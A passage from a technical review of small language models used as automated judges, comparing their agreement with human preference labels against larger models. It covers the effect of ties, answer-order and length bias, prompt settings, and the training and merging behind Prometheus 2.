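Label noise also narrows the measured gap between judges. Each Arena pair has a single vote, and if that vote matches the majority preference 85% of the time, each point of real difference between two judges appears as only 0.7 points. Llama-3.1-70B led Qwen2.5-7B by 10.9 points on RewardBench. If RewardBench's labels were free of noise and the real difference were the same on the Arena, the Arena lead would be about 7.6 points. The actual lead was 5.1 points, so noise could account for roughly half of the drop from 10.9.

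The rest probably reflects the kind of choice being judged. Many RewardBench pairs set a sound answer against one with a definite flaw, such as a calculation mistake, and a judge that can't find the flaw has little other basis for choosing. An Arena visitor may instead be choosing between two acceptable answers on tone or level of detail. A more capable judge has less of an advantage there, because there may be no mistake to find.

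Such differences can appear within a single collection. On the 59 HHH Alignment pairs that test helpfulness, Mistral-7B was right on 35 and GPT-4-1106 on 53. On the 43 pairs in the "other" category, they were right on 35 and 36. Both comparisons are imprecise because they use so few pairs, but an average of 67.4% doesn't describe either group well.

Agreement also depends on how a study runs its judges. When Badshah and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 75.7% to 80.7% on RewardBench, while Qwen2.5-32B rose only from 88.1% to 89.4%. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 12.4 points to 8.7. The 7B judge gained much less on the Arena, rising from 75.1% to 76.6%.

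Labelled examples can also help a small judge. Jung and colleagues ran each judge five times, each time with five examples of human choices in the prompt, and combined the results. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.4%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose by one point to 73.4%, so the gap between them halved. On TL;DR, both judges improved by about three points, so the gap hardly changed.

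Under favourable conditions, a small judge has matched GPT-4. Salinas and colleagues searched 4,480 combinations of open model, prompt and settings, chose the best ones using Arena votes, and tested them on PandaLM's human labels. Without any training for the task, their best judge with fewer than ten billion parameters scored 67%, the same as GPT-4. Always choosing the longer answer scored 60% on the same data, which makes this result less impressive. Their mid-sized judge, with at most 32 billion parameters, reached 78%. On new Arena votes, the small judge scored 45%, the same as Qwen2.5-7B with the default prompt on a different sample.

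### How one judge can score 45% and 75%

Qwen2.5-7B agreed with 45% of Arena votes in a study by Salinas and colleagues and 75% in one by Badshah and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from pairs that voters had called ties, which Salinas and colleagues kept and Badshah and colleagues dropped.

If 30% of Arena votes are ties, slightly more than the 27% in Auto-J's test set, a judge that never declares a tie and is right on 75.1% of the other pairs would score 0.7 × 75.1 = 52.6%. Ties would then explain about 22 of the 30 points between the two results.

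Almost eight points of the gap remain. A judge allowed to declare ties may do so on pairs where the voter had a clear preference, and each such verdict counts as an error. The studies also used different prompts and samples. Salinas and colleagues used votes released in 2024, and the two studies may have covered different periods of the Arena, with different models answering. The larger judges show a similar shortfall. Llama-3.1-70B's 80.2% would become about 56% with ties kept, whereas Qwen2.5-72B scored 50%, so the cause is unlikely to be a weakness specific to small models.

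If 30% of votes are ties, the word count's 42% corresponds to 60% of the decided pairs. Based on Badshah and colleagues' results, a 7B judge would beat the word count by 15 points on those pairs. If the judge in the other study never declared a tie, its 45% corresponds to 64%, a lead of only four points. Testing both methods on the same sample would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

### The spread across twenty annotation tasks

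People also use judges for tasks other than choosing between chatbot answers. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compiled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human annotations of more than 70,000 items, and had eleven models annotate the same items. JUDGE-BENCH is unrelated to JudgeBench, the benchmark of mostly technical questions. The annotators had judged, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a summary was faithful to its source and how good a translation was. Where possible, the models received the same instructions as the annotators.

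The researchers measured agreement on categorical labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level. For grades, they used Spearman's correlation, which compares how the judge and the people rank the items. Below are selected results for GPT-4o, the strongest judge overall, and two small models.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
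| Which output follows the instruction (LLMBar, natural) | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| The same, with misleading outputs (LLMBar, adversarial) | Kappa | 0.58 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Is a summary factually consistent (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Is a sentence acceptable English (CoLA) | Kappa | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Quality of reasoning on school mathematics (ROSCOE) | Spearman | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
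| Quality of generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| English–German translation (WMT 2020) | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Average kappa across all the categorical datasets was 0.28 for GPT-4o, 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.16 for Mistral-7B. On the graded datasets, the average correlation was 0.50 for GPT-4o, 0.27 for Llama and 0.33 for Mistral, so neither small model was better on both types. The gap between the small models and GPT-4o ranged from zero on sentence acceptability to more than 0.7 on LLMBar's misleading outputs. On some safety datasets, all the large models agreed with people less often than expected by chance, so they were not a useful benchmark for the small ones.

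LLMBar is the closest of these tasks to the comparisons in the rest of the literature, because each item pairs an output that follows the instruction with one that does not. If the first and second outputs are correct about equally often, the kappas on the natural items imply that GPT-4o was right about 92% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 79% and Mistral-7B 65%. For the adversarial items, the dataset's creators wrote wrong outputs that look good on the surface, in order to fool a model judge. GPT-4o was still right about 79% of the time on these items, but both small judges fell to around 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

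The apparent wins for small models need checking because Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable replies with random grades. On SummEval, Mistral-7B scored 0.40 against GPT-4o's 0.35, but about 13% of GPT-4o's replies were unusable, while all of Mistral-7B's were usable. Random replacement also hurt Starling-7B, another small model, which gave usable replies only 70% of the time across the whole collection and had an average correlation of about 0.12 on the graded tasks.

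All eleven models correlated better with non-expert annotators than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up. If so, a small judge validated on votes from the general public could do worse than expected at matching specialists' opinions. The researchers recommend checking any judge against human labels for the specific task before using it.

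### Comparisons with the models of 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, Mikhailov and colleagues published the most recent comparison of small and frontier judges on human labels. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose "A", "B" or "tie" on five questions: which answer was more relevant, more natural, more truthful, safer and better overall. In the main test, each judge had to return all five verdicts in one reply. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with 31.7% of the labels and Llama-3.1-8B with 27.8%, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 and 68.8% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

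A gap of 34 to 41 points is far larger than any in the English studies without ties, but much of it has little to do with the judges' ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The two small judges produced readable verdicts only about 74% of the time, and the researchers counted the rest as errors. Among the readable verdicts, agreement was about 43% for Qwen2.5-7B and 37% for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for a written reason before each verdict made the three weakest judges' replies easier to read and improved their scores.

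Ties account for more of it. Annotators saw no difference in safety on 95% of pairs and none in truthfulness on 72%, so a program that always answered "tie" would score 47.7%, well above both small judges. On overall quality, only 14% of labels were ties, and the judges' scores were closer together. Those scores are macro-F1. For each of the three labels, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 is the average of the three. Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.4, Qwen2.5-7B 29.3 and GPT-5 49.8. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, scored highest, at 51.0.

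Small judges may also be weaker in languages such as Yoruba and Urdu than in English, which would widen their gap with large judges when results are averaged over seven languages. More importantly, the study compared small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with newer large ones, so it can't show how a small model from 2026 would perform.

In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people submitted a dataset and a question, then voted between complete analyses by two unnamed models. On 500 of these votes, three large models from 2026 agreed with the user more often than the 50% expected from guessing: GPT-5.6 Luna 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. All three scored below the 80% that GPT-4-1106, a model from 2023, reached on MT-Bench, which uses a different kind of task.

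The judges and users seem to have weighed figures and correctness differently. Users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, and the judges did so 57% of the time on average. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of those cases, but users picked it in only 41%. A more capable judge may therefore agree with human votes no more often than an older one, if it notices faults that voters overlook or don't mind. No small judges were included, so it is unknown whether one would have agreed with users much less often than these judges did.

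*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs* is the short question behind another recent test, this one in customer service.

*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) reports that models with nine billion parameters agreed with the reference verdicts less than half as much as their 27-billion-parameter counterparts, scoring 0.18 against 0.45 in one family and 0.14 against 0.43 in another. The verdicts came from GPT-6.1-Sol instead of people, and the models were decision models, which the study considers as replacements for general-purpose language models. The result suggests that size still matters for judging in 2026, but it does not show how much size affects agreement with human preferences.

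A brief search found no study that compares a small model of the Qwen3 generation or later with a 2026 frontier judge on agreement with human votes between chatbot answers. The claim that a 7B judge is "20 points behind" comes from comparing Mistral-7B with GPT-4, and the claim that it is "five points behind" comes from comparing Qwen2.5-7B with larger open models that were not at the frontier. Both figures describe particular models from 2023 and 2024.

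Noise in Arena votes roughly limits how far a better judge can outscore a 7B judge. If a single Arena vote matches the majority preference 85% of the time, a judge that always sides with the majority scores 85%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75% on Arena pairs without ties, so a perfect judge of majority preference would lead it by about ten points on that sample. A larger lead would require predicting when individual voters disagree with the majority. This limit doesn't apply to cleaner labels, such as those of RewardBench, where the 7B judge falls further short.

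Anyone who needs a current figure can run a small judge and a frontier judge on the same human-labelled pairs, but a few hundred pairs may be too few to measure the gap in agreement reliably. If exactly one judge matches the human label on 25% of pairs, a measured gap of five points has a margin of error of about 4.4 points with 500 pairs and 2.2 points with 2,000.

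## Answer order, length and prompt wording as sources of error

Some of a small judge's errors come from missing knowledge, and only a better model will fix them. Others come from how the comparison is presented, such as which answer comes first or what format the prompt asks for. These are easier to study because a researcher can change the presentation, keep the answers the same, and count how many verdicts change.

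### Answer order

If a judge changes its preference when two answers swap places, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) counted these "position flips" for four small judges. On 534 pairs from JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B flipped on 37% and Llama-3.1-8B on 40%. On 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench, they flipped on 17% and 19%. When the researchers repeated 100 JudgeBench pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, so randomness did not cause the flips. Swapping the order of those pairs changed 30 of Qwen3-8B's verdicts and 43 of Llama's.

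Flips put a limit on accuracy. A judge that sees each pair in one random order will be right on half of its flipping pairs, on average. If f is the share of pairs that flip and c is the judge's accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy = f/2 + (1 − f)c

Qwen3-8B could score at most 81% on JudgeBench and 91% on MT-Bench, even if all its stable verdicts were right. On JudgeBench, the four judges were right on only 60% to 69% of stable pairs, so flips caused a little under half of Qwen3-8B's errors.

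A verdict may flip when the answers are swapped because the judge consistently favours one position, or because the answers are so close that small details decide between them. *Reliability without Validity* measures position bias as how far the share of verdicts for the first position, counted over both orders, is from one half. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, this ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Llama 3.3 70B at 0.057. Size does not fully explain the differences, since GPT-5.4 (0.083) was more biased than the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini (0.047).

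If a judge sees each pair in both orders and never declares a tie, a pair with a consistent winner gives one verdict to each position. The share of verdicts going to a position can move away from one half only when the judge changes its preferred answer after the order is swapped. A bias of 0.192 would require such flips on at least 38% of pairs, more than twice the rate that Shaik and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain much of the difference, and any ties would distort the bias figure.

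Flip rates measured in one setting are a poor guide to those in another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three judges compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. It counted a flip unless the judge preferred the same answer both times or called a tie both times. The flip rate was 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B. Random guessing would give 50% without ties and 67% with them, so position must have had a systematic effect on Llama3-8B's choices.

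A model's position bias can even change direction between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared pairs of summaries, and its verdict depended on their order for 329 pairs. In both orders, it chose whichever summary came second on 273 of those pairs and whichever came first on 27. A developer therefore can't measure the bias on one task and use the result to correct for it on another.

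Order also affects direct scoring, because a rubric has to list the possible grades in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies this effect in six open judges, the smallest being Qwen3.5-9B. Its remedy is to rotate the list so that each grade appears equally often in each position. With a five-point scale, the judge has to read every answer ten times.

### Averaging the two orders

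A pairwise comparison has only two possible orders, so two readings are enough. Badshah and colleagues show the judge both orders and average the probability that it prefers a given answer. Suppose the judge gives answer X a probability of 0.80 when X comes first and 0.45 when X comes second. Its two choices conflict, because it chose the first answer both times. The average is 0.625, so the verdict is X, the answer it preferred more strongly.

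A little algebra shows why this works. Let q be the judge's lean towards X, measured in logits, and b the push that the first position gives to whichever answer is there. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the average probability is

p̄ = ½[σ(q + b) + σ(q − b)]

The average is above one half exactly when q is positive, however large b is. So position does not affect the final verdict, provided that its push is equally strong in both orders. In the example, q is about 0.6 and b is about 0.8. Averaging does not correct the verdict when q itself favours the wrong answer.

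Badshah and colleagues' results, with ties excluded, show how much accuracy this adds:

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order → both | RewardBench, one order → both | Chatbot Arena, one order → both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1% → 73.8% | 75.7% → 80.7% | 75.1% → 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.2% → 76.6% | 85.0% → 87.4% | 77.9% → 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.3% → 78.4% | 88.1% → 89.4% | 78.1% → 79.2% |
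| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.5% → 76.7% | 86.6% → 88.0% | 80.2% → 81.0% |

Averaging the verdict over both answer orders can improve accuracy only on pairs where swapping the order flips the verdict. A single order gets half of these pairs right on average, so the gain is f(a − ½), where f is the share of pairs that flip and a is the accuracy of the averaged verdict on them. If Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 20% of pairs in each collection, its five-point gain on RewardBench would mean that averaging got 75% of the flipped pairs right. On MT-Bench the figure would be under 54%, barely better than chance. The difference probably reflects the kind of pair in each collection. When one answer has a definite flaw, the judge may still lean towards the sound one despite the effect of position, whereas pairs that flip on MT-Bench may be toss-ups for people too.

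Reading each pair in both orders doubles the computation. Running a 14B judge once takes about as much computation, and in these tests it did better on all three collections than the 7B judge did with both orders. But the 14B judge needs twice the memory, so averaging the two orders makes most sense for someone whose hardware can't hold the larger model.

Recording a tie when the two answer orders give conflicting verdicts is common, but it discards the strength of each preference. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared this practice with adding up the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders. On pairs whose labels people had checked, summing the probabilities raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with the labels from 75.7% to 81.7%, level with Llama-3.1-70B (81.6%) and GPT-4o (81.5%) under the same method. Part of the gain came from the judge declaring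 fewer ties on pairs with a clear winner. The share of four-answer sets in which the 8B judge contradicted itself, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, also fell from 20.3% to 3.8%.

Users may be able to skip the second reading on most pairs. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from a judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one flipping and one stable JudgeBench pair, the classifier ranked the flipping pair as riskier 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 62% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers did not test how many readings this would avoid, and the method works only if the user can access the model's activations.

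### Length and style

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both answer orders does not reduce a preference for length, because swapping the answers doesn't change which one is longer. This preference is also harder to measure than a preference for position, because a judge that often picks the longer answer may be biased, or the longer answers may be better.

*Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation on MT-Bench between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The highest correlation among its 21 judges was 0.010, and Qwen 3 8B's was 0.001. These figures are puzzlingly low. If people prefer longer answers on MT-Bench, as they seem to on Chatbot Arena, judges that agree with them about 80% of the time should also show some correlation with length. Either people have no such preference on MT-Bench or the measure fails to detect it.

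Editing the answers gives more direct evidence. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a fine-tuned 8B model's answers in one respect at a time and had GPT-4o-mini compare each version with a fixed opponent's answers. Changing one important fact per answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. GPT-4o-mini may have missed some of the false facts, so the 13% drop could reflect undetected errors as well as the little weight it gave to accuracy.

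Feuer and colleagues also asked four GPT and Claude judges for separate preferences on five criteria. Across the models under evaluation, style scores correlated with overall scores at 0.999, and conciseness scores at only 0.11. That alone does not prove that style drove the verdicts, since a judge that prefers an answer overall may rate it highly on every criterion. They did not test small open judges. The closest evidence for those is that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B scored below chance on LLMBar's misleading outputs.

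Nevertheless, Arena-Hard, the benchmark whose judging method Feuer and colleagues adapted, had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena across eight leading models. A judge swayed by style can agree with people because people are partly swayed by it too. Suppose voters prefer the longer answer on 60% of pairs. A judge follows length alone on a quarter of pairs and is right 80% of the time on the others, whichever answer is longer. Its agreement with the voters is

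0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 80% = 75%

which would be a typical score for a good 7B judge. But it agrees with voters on 85% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer and on only 60% of those where they chose the shorter one. If a developer used this judge to compare a terse chatbot with a wordy one, most of its errors would favour the wordy one, and collecting more verdicts would not cancel them out.

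Reporting agreement separately for these two groups of pairs would expose the problem without further testing. Prompts often tell the judge to ignore length, but it may still be influenced by it. Developers can also estimate the effect of length statistically and remove it from the results. This could lower agreement with voters who like long answers, so a developer has to decide whether to predict votes or correct for the voters' preference for length.

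### Prompt wording and output format

Researchers usually write a judge's prompt by intuition, and two studies of the same model may differ in several settings at once. Salinas and colleagues tested all 4,480 combinations of eight settings. The table shows each setting and how it affected agreement with Arena votes.

| Setting | Options | Effect on agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Seven open models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters | Largest effect; bigger models generally better |
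| Output format | Five formats | Almost as large; a score for each answer works best |
| Temperature | 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | Higher temperatures hurt |
| Answer order | One order, or the average of both | Averaging helps |
| Worked example in the prompt | With or without | Helps large models, confuses small ones |
| Judge's own answer to the request | With or without | Hurts |
| Explanation of the verdict | With or without | Hurts |
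| JSON (a structured data format) | With or without | Little effect |

The five formats were a letter for the better answer, a graded verdict running from "A much better" to "B much better", a score from 0 to 10 for each answer, a single number between 0 and 1, and an average of scores on five criteria such as clarity and conciseness. Small models were more sensitive to the format than large ones and did poorly with the more complicated formats. Scoring both answers may work well partly because equal scores can record a tie, and the Arena votes included ties.

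Testing every combination on every vote would have taken almost 16 million verdicts, so the search ran in three rounds, which reduced the total to 4.7 million. All 4,480 combinations judged 400 pairs, the best 1,200 then judged 1,200 pairs, and the best 400 of those judged the full 3,548. Whether a combination advanced depended on its cost as well as its agreement.

The effects in the table come from the first round. Salinas and colleagues took the 100 combinations with the highest agreement, separately for models below and above ten billion parameters, and counted how often each option appeared. With only 400 pairs, each combination's score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the top 100 were partly determined by chance. The counts are more reliable than any single combination's place in the top 100, because every option started in an equal number of combinations with each model.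 Prompts that suited one small model tended to suit the others, and the same was true among large models. A prompt tuned on a 70B judge may therefore be a bad choice for a 7B one.

The harm from explanations is surprising, since the standard prompt by Zheng and colleagues includes an instruction to write one. Mikhailov and colleagues found that written reasons helped the weakest judges, partly by making their replies easier to read. Salinas and colleagues had less to gain from more readable replies because they forced the JSON replies to follow a valid format. They also warned that their conclusions might change for models trained to reason, but such training does not necessarily help a small judge. When Wang and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, it gave contradictory judgments on 45% of sets of four answers, more than twice the rate of the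 ordinary model.

After tuning, the best small judge reached 45% on new Arena votes, barely above the length rule and still below the tuned medium and large judges, which reached 47% and 49%. The search may have helped more than the 45% suggests. Qwen2.5-7B also reached 45% with the default prompt, but that was on a random sample, whereas Salinas and colleagues kept only specific and demanding requests for the search.

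Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found much smaller effects on accuracy. Ten reasoning models, none in the 7B class, judged whether proposed answers to 600 difficult questions were right, with the correct answers included in the prompt. Accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3% across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. Having the correct answers left little for better wording to improve. The labels also came largely from the judges' own consensus, which tends to raise their scores.

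Prompt wording changed the kind of error much more. Approvals of wrong answers made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt containing detailed instructions and examples. Model choice had the largest effect in this study too. On the 47 most ambiguous items, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Prompt wording could well affect accuracy more for chatbot preferences, where there is no correct answer and people disagree with each other.

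### Repeatable verdicts that are wrong

Getting the same verdicts from a judge on two identical runs is weak evidence that the judge is reliable. A judge that always picks the first answer would pass this test, and at a temperature of zero almost any judge will repeat its verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias in *Reliability without Validity*, yet its agreement with itself across repeated runs was at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

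In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) compared how repeatable model judges' grades were with how closely they matched human grades. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people graded all 300 answers from 0 to 100, and Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B graded each answer three times with a fixed rubric.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
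| --- | --- | --- |
| Same grade all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human grade | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human grade | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human grade | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The judge that repeated its own grades more often agreed less with people. Based on the squared correlations, the judges' grades accounted for only about 8% and 12% of the variation in the human grades. The two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with people, so a developer who checked one small judge against the other would also have overestimated its agreement with people. Answer length explained little of the disagreement with people, as adjusting for it moved the correlations only to 0.265 and 0.364.

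The correlations with human judgments differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On factual questions, they were 0.59 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen. On mathematics they were 0.03 and 0.51, and on writing both were below 0.16. Each subject had only 60 answers, so these figures are rough.

Several features of the test limit what it shows about pairwise preferences. The judges graded single answers, all from a very weak model, with a median length of 77 characters. If most of the answers were bad in similar ways, they differed little in quality, which tends to lower correlations. The annotators also agreed more closely than people usually do on open-ended text, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two of them. If they shared a marking convention that was missing from the judges' rubric, this would explain their agreement and make the judges look worse. Tiwari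 tested no large judge, so the low correlations can't be attributed to the judges' small size.

### Lenient and strict judges

Both of Tiwari's judges gave scores that were too high, Llama's by 23 points out of 100. A constant excess like this can change which answers reach a pass mark, but it doesn't affect a correlation or a choice between two answers.

Small judges can be strict. In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-4.1-mini answer the same yes-or-no questions about physics statements that language models had translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When asked whether GPT-5.1's first attempts preserved the logic of the original, GPT-4.1-mini answered yes 76.5% of the time and the 7B judge 28%. Across about 6,000 pairs of verdicts, the two judges' answers correlated modestly, at 0.28 to 0.37 depending on the question and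 setting. When the judges disagreed about translations by the two strongest models, GPT-4.1-mini answered yes and the 7B judge answered no over 95% of the time.

When the 7B judge approved a translation by GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini agreed 91% to 100% of the time. Meadows and colleagues therefore regard the translations the 7B judge approved as a high-confidence subset. But GPT-4.1-mini approved roughly 80% of GPT-5.1's translations overall, so the gain is smaller than the agreement rate suggests.

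The 7B judge was stricter overall than GPT-4.1-mini, and it also distinguished less between models. On overall code quality, GPT-4.1-mini approved between 6.5% and 79.5% of first attempts, depending on which of the five models wrote them, while the 7B judge approved between 8% and 27%. The 7B judge was slightly more generous to the worst model and much harsher to the best. Both judges ranked GPT-5.1 first on every question, but the 7B judge's approval rates for the weaker models were too close together to rank them reliably. No people labelled these items, so the 7B judge may have been too strict or GPT-4.1-mini too lenient.

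The two studies used different tasks, rubrics and models, and any of these differences could explain why one found small judges generous and the other found one harsh. A developer who needs a pass mark will have to set it using human grades from the same task, and reset it after changing the prompt or the model.

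## Prometheus 2 and other judges trained for the task

Prometheus 2, the best-documented case of fine-tuning a model to judge, raised Mistral-7B's agreement with people by 7 percentage points on MT-Bench and 14 on Auto-J's test set. Researchers disagree about how much of such a gain carries over to other data. Newer general-purpose models have caught up with some of the fine-tuned judges.

### The Prometheus 2 recipe

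Kim and colleagues started from the Feedback Collection, the dataset used to train the first Prometheus. It has 100,000 graded answers, five for each of 20,000 requests, with one at every grade from 1 to 5. Each request comes with a reference answer and one of 1,000 criteria, such as whether the answer uses humour effectively, along with a description of what earns each grade. GPT-4 wrote the requests, the answers and the feedback explaining each grade.

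The Preference Collection contains 200,000 pairs, made by pairing the five graded answers to each request in all ten possible ways. The answer with the higher grade counted as the winner, so no new labels were needed. GPT-4-1106 then wrote new feedback for each pair, describing what the two answers had in common and where they differed. Five annotators checked 200 examples and found that the feedback fitted the verdict in 99.5% of them. In 88% of cases, they preferred the new feedback to the separate feedback on the two answers joined together.

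These pairs are probably easier to judge than those on Chatbot Arena. None are ties, and in six out of ten the grades differ by at least two points. The labels also reflect GPT-4's standard for a good answer, since no person chose any of the winners.

Kim and colleagues then trained two copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, one on each dataset, to write feedback followed by a verdict. Finally, they merged the two copies into one model. In the simplest kind of merging, each parameter of the final model is a weighted average of the same parameter in the two trained models:

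θ_final = αθ_d + (1 − α)θ_p

Here θ_d is the parameters of the model trained on direct scoring, θ_p is those of the model trained on pairwise comparison, and α is the weight given to θ_d. If a parameter is 0.54 in one model and 0.48 in the other, an α of 0.5 gives 0.51. The merged model is the same size as each of the two original models and takes no more compute to run.

The researchers used a variant called DARE-Linear. It is easier to understand if the formula is rewritten in terms of changes from the original Mistral parameters, θ₀:

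θ_final = θ₀ + α(θ_d − θ₀) + (1 − α)(θ_p − θ₀)

DARE-Linear sets a random selection of these changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, so if it drops half, it doubles the others. The reasoning is that many changes made by fine-tuning are redundant. One table of settings in the paper lists plain linear merging for the 7B model, but the text names DARE-Linear, and the published scores match the DARE-Linear results.

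### Why merging beat joint training

Kim and colleagues also trained one model on both datasets together, which is a more obvious way to get a judge that can do both tasks. The table shows how often each version of the 7B model agreed with people, excluding ties.

| Training | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J test set | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4% | 63.8% | 60.9% | 64.1% |
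| Direct scoring only | 73.3% | 56.8% | 64.4% | 64.8% |
| Pairwise comparison only | 78.7% | 67.1% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| Both datasets together | 80.1% | 65.5% | 73.6% | 73.1% |
| Separate training, then merging | 74.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% | 73.5% |

Joint training seems to have made the two tasks interfere with each other. The effect was clearest in direct scoring, where the jointly trained model's grades had an average correlation of 0.49 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.54 for a model trained only on direct scoring and about 0.6 for the merged model. The researchers' best guess is that the tasks are similar enough for one set of parameters to handle both, but different enough to interfere during training. They admit they can't explain in theory why merging works.

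The benefit of merging seems to come from combining training in direct scoring with training in pairwise comparison. Averaging several models often cancels out some of their random errors, but that alone doesn't explain the gain. Merging two models trained on pairwise comparison with different random seeds lowered average agreement from 72.6% to 72.2%, and merging two direct-scoring models didn't help with pairwise comparison either.

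Merging helps little for someone who only needs pairwise verdicts from a 7B judge. Training on pairwise comparison alone accounts for 8.5 of the 9.4 points gained on average, and merging adds the other 0.9. The merged model beats the jointly trained one by only 0.4 points on average and is worse on HHH Alignment. Merging had a much bigger advantage over joint training, 3.9 points, in the larger version of Prometheus 2, which is based on Mixtral-8x7B (about 47 billion parameters).

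The choice of merging method also affects the headline results. Kim and colleagues tried six methods on the 7B model and chose DARE-Linear for its average score on the same benchmarks they used to report its performance. DARE-Linear had the highest score on MT-Bench and Auto-J's test set, but tied for the lowest on HHH Alignment. On MT-Bench, it scored 70.8%, compared with 67.3% for plain linear merging. Some of its lead may be due to chance and might not hold on new data.

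### How much of the gap to GPT-4 the training closed

The benefit of training can be expressed as a share of the original gap:

share closed = (trained − untrained) / (GPT-4 − untrained)

On MT-Bench, training raised the 7B model's score from 63.82% to 70.78%, closing 43% of the gap to GPT-4-1106, which scored 79.90%. The table gives the same calculation for all three sets of human labels, along with Auto-J's scores.

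| Human labels, ties left out | Mistral-7B | Prometheus 2 (7B) | GPT-4-1106 | Share closed | Auto-J (13B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 63.82% | 70.78% | 79.90% | 43% | 69.12% |
| Auto-J test set | 60.94% | 75.07% | 83.12% | 64% | 76.64% |
| HHH Alignment | 67.42% | 74.66% | 90.95% | 31% | 75.57% |

With plain linear merging, the shares for MT-Bench and Auto-J's test set would have been 21% and 58%.

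Kim and colleagues also claim that the Prometheus 2 models at least halved the gap between existing open specialists and proprietary models. This is wrong for the 7B model, which reduced the gap with GPT-4 on MT-Bench by 15%, from Auto-J's 10.78 points to 9.12. On the other two sets, the 7B model was further behind than Auto-J, although Auto-J was trained on data similar to its own test set.

The claim is closer to the truth for the 8x7B model, whose gap to GPT-4 was smaller than Auto-J's by 52% on Auto-J's test set, 65% on HHH Alignment and 26% on MT-Bench. But UltraRM, another open specialist model with 13 billion parameters, had already come within 7.24 points of GPT-4 on HHH Alignment, and the 8x7B model's gap there was only a quarter smaller than UltraRM's.

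Most of the 8x7B model's score on MT-Bench came from its base model, Mixtral, which agreed with people on 71.42% of pairs before it was trained as a judge and 71.96% afterwards. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The training helped more on other tests, adding 6.5 points on Auto-J's test set and 8.1 on HHH Alignment. But on MT-Bench, Mixtral without this training did slightly better than the trained 7B model.

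The 7B model's best result was 93.25% on Preference Bench, a test set that Kim and colleagues built in the same way as the Preference Collection. GPT-4-1106 scored 85.50% on it, although it beat the 7B model by 8 to 16 points on the human labels. The 7B model had apparently learned how winners are chosen in this kind of data, which does little to help a developer predict what people will prefer.

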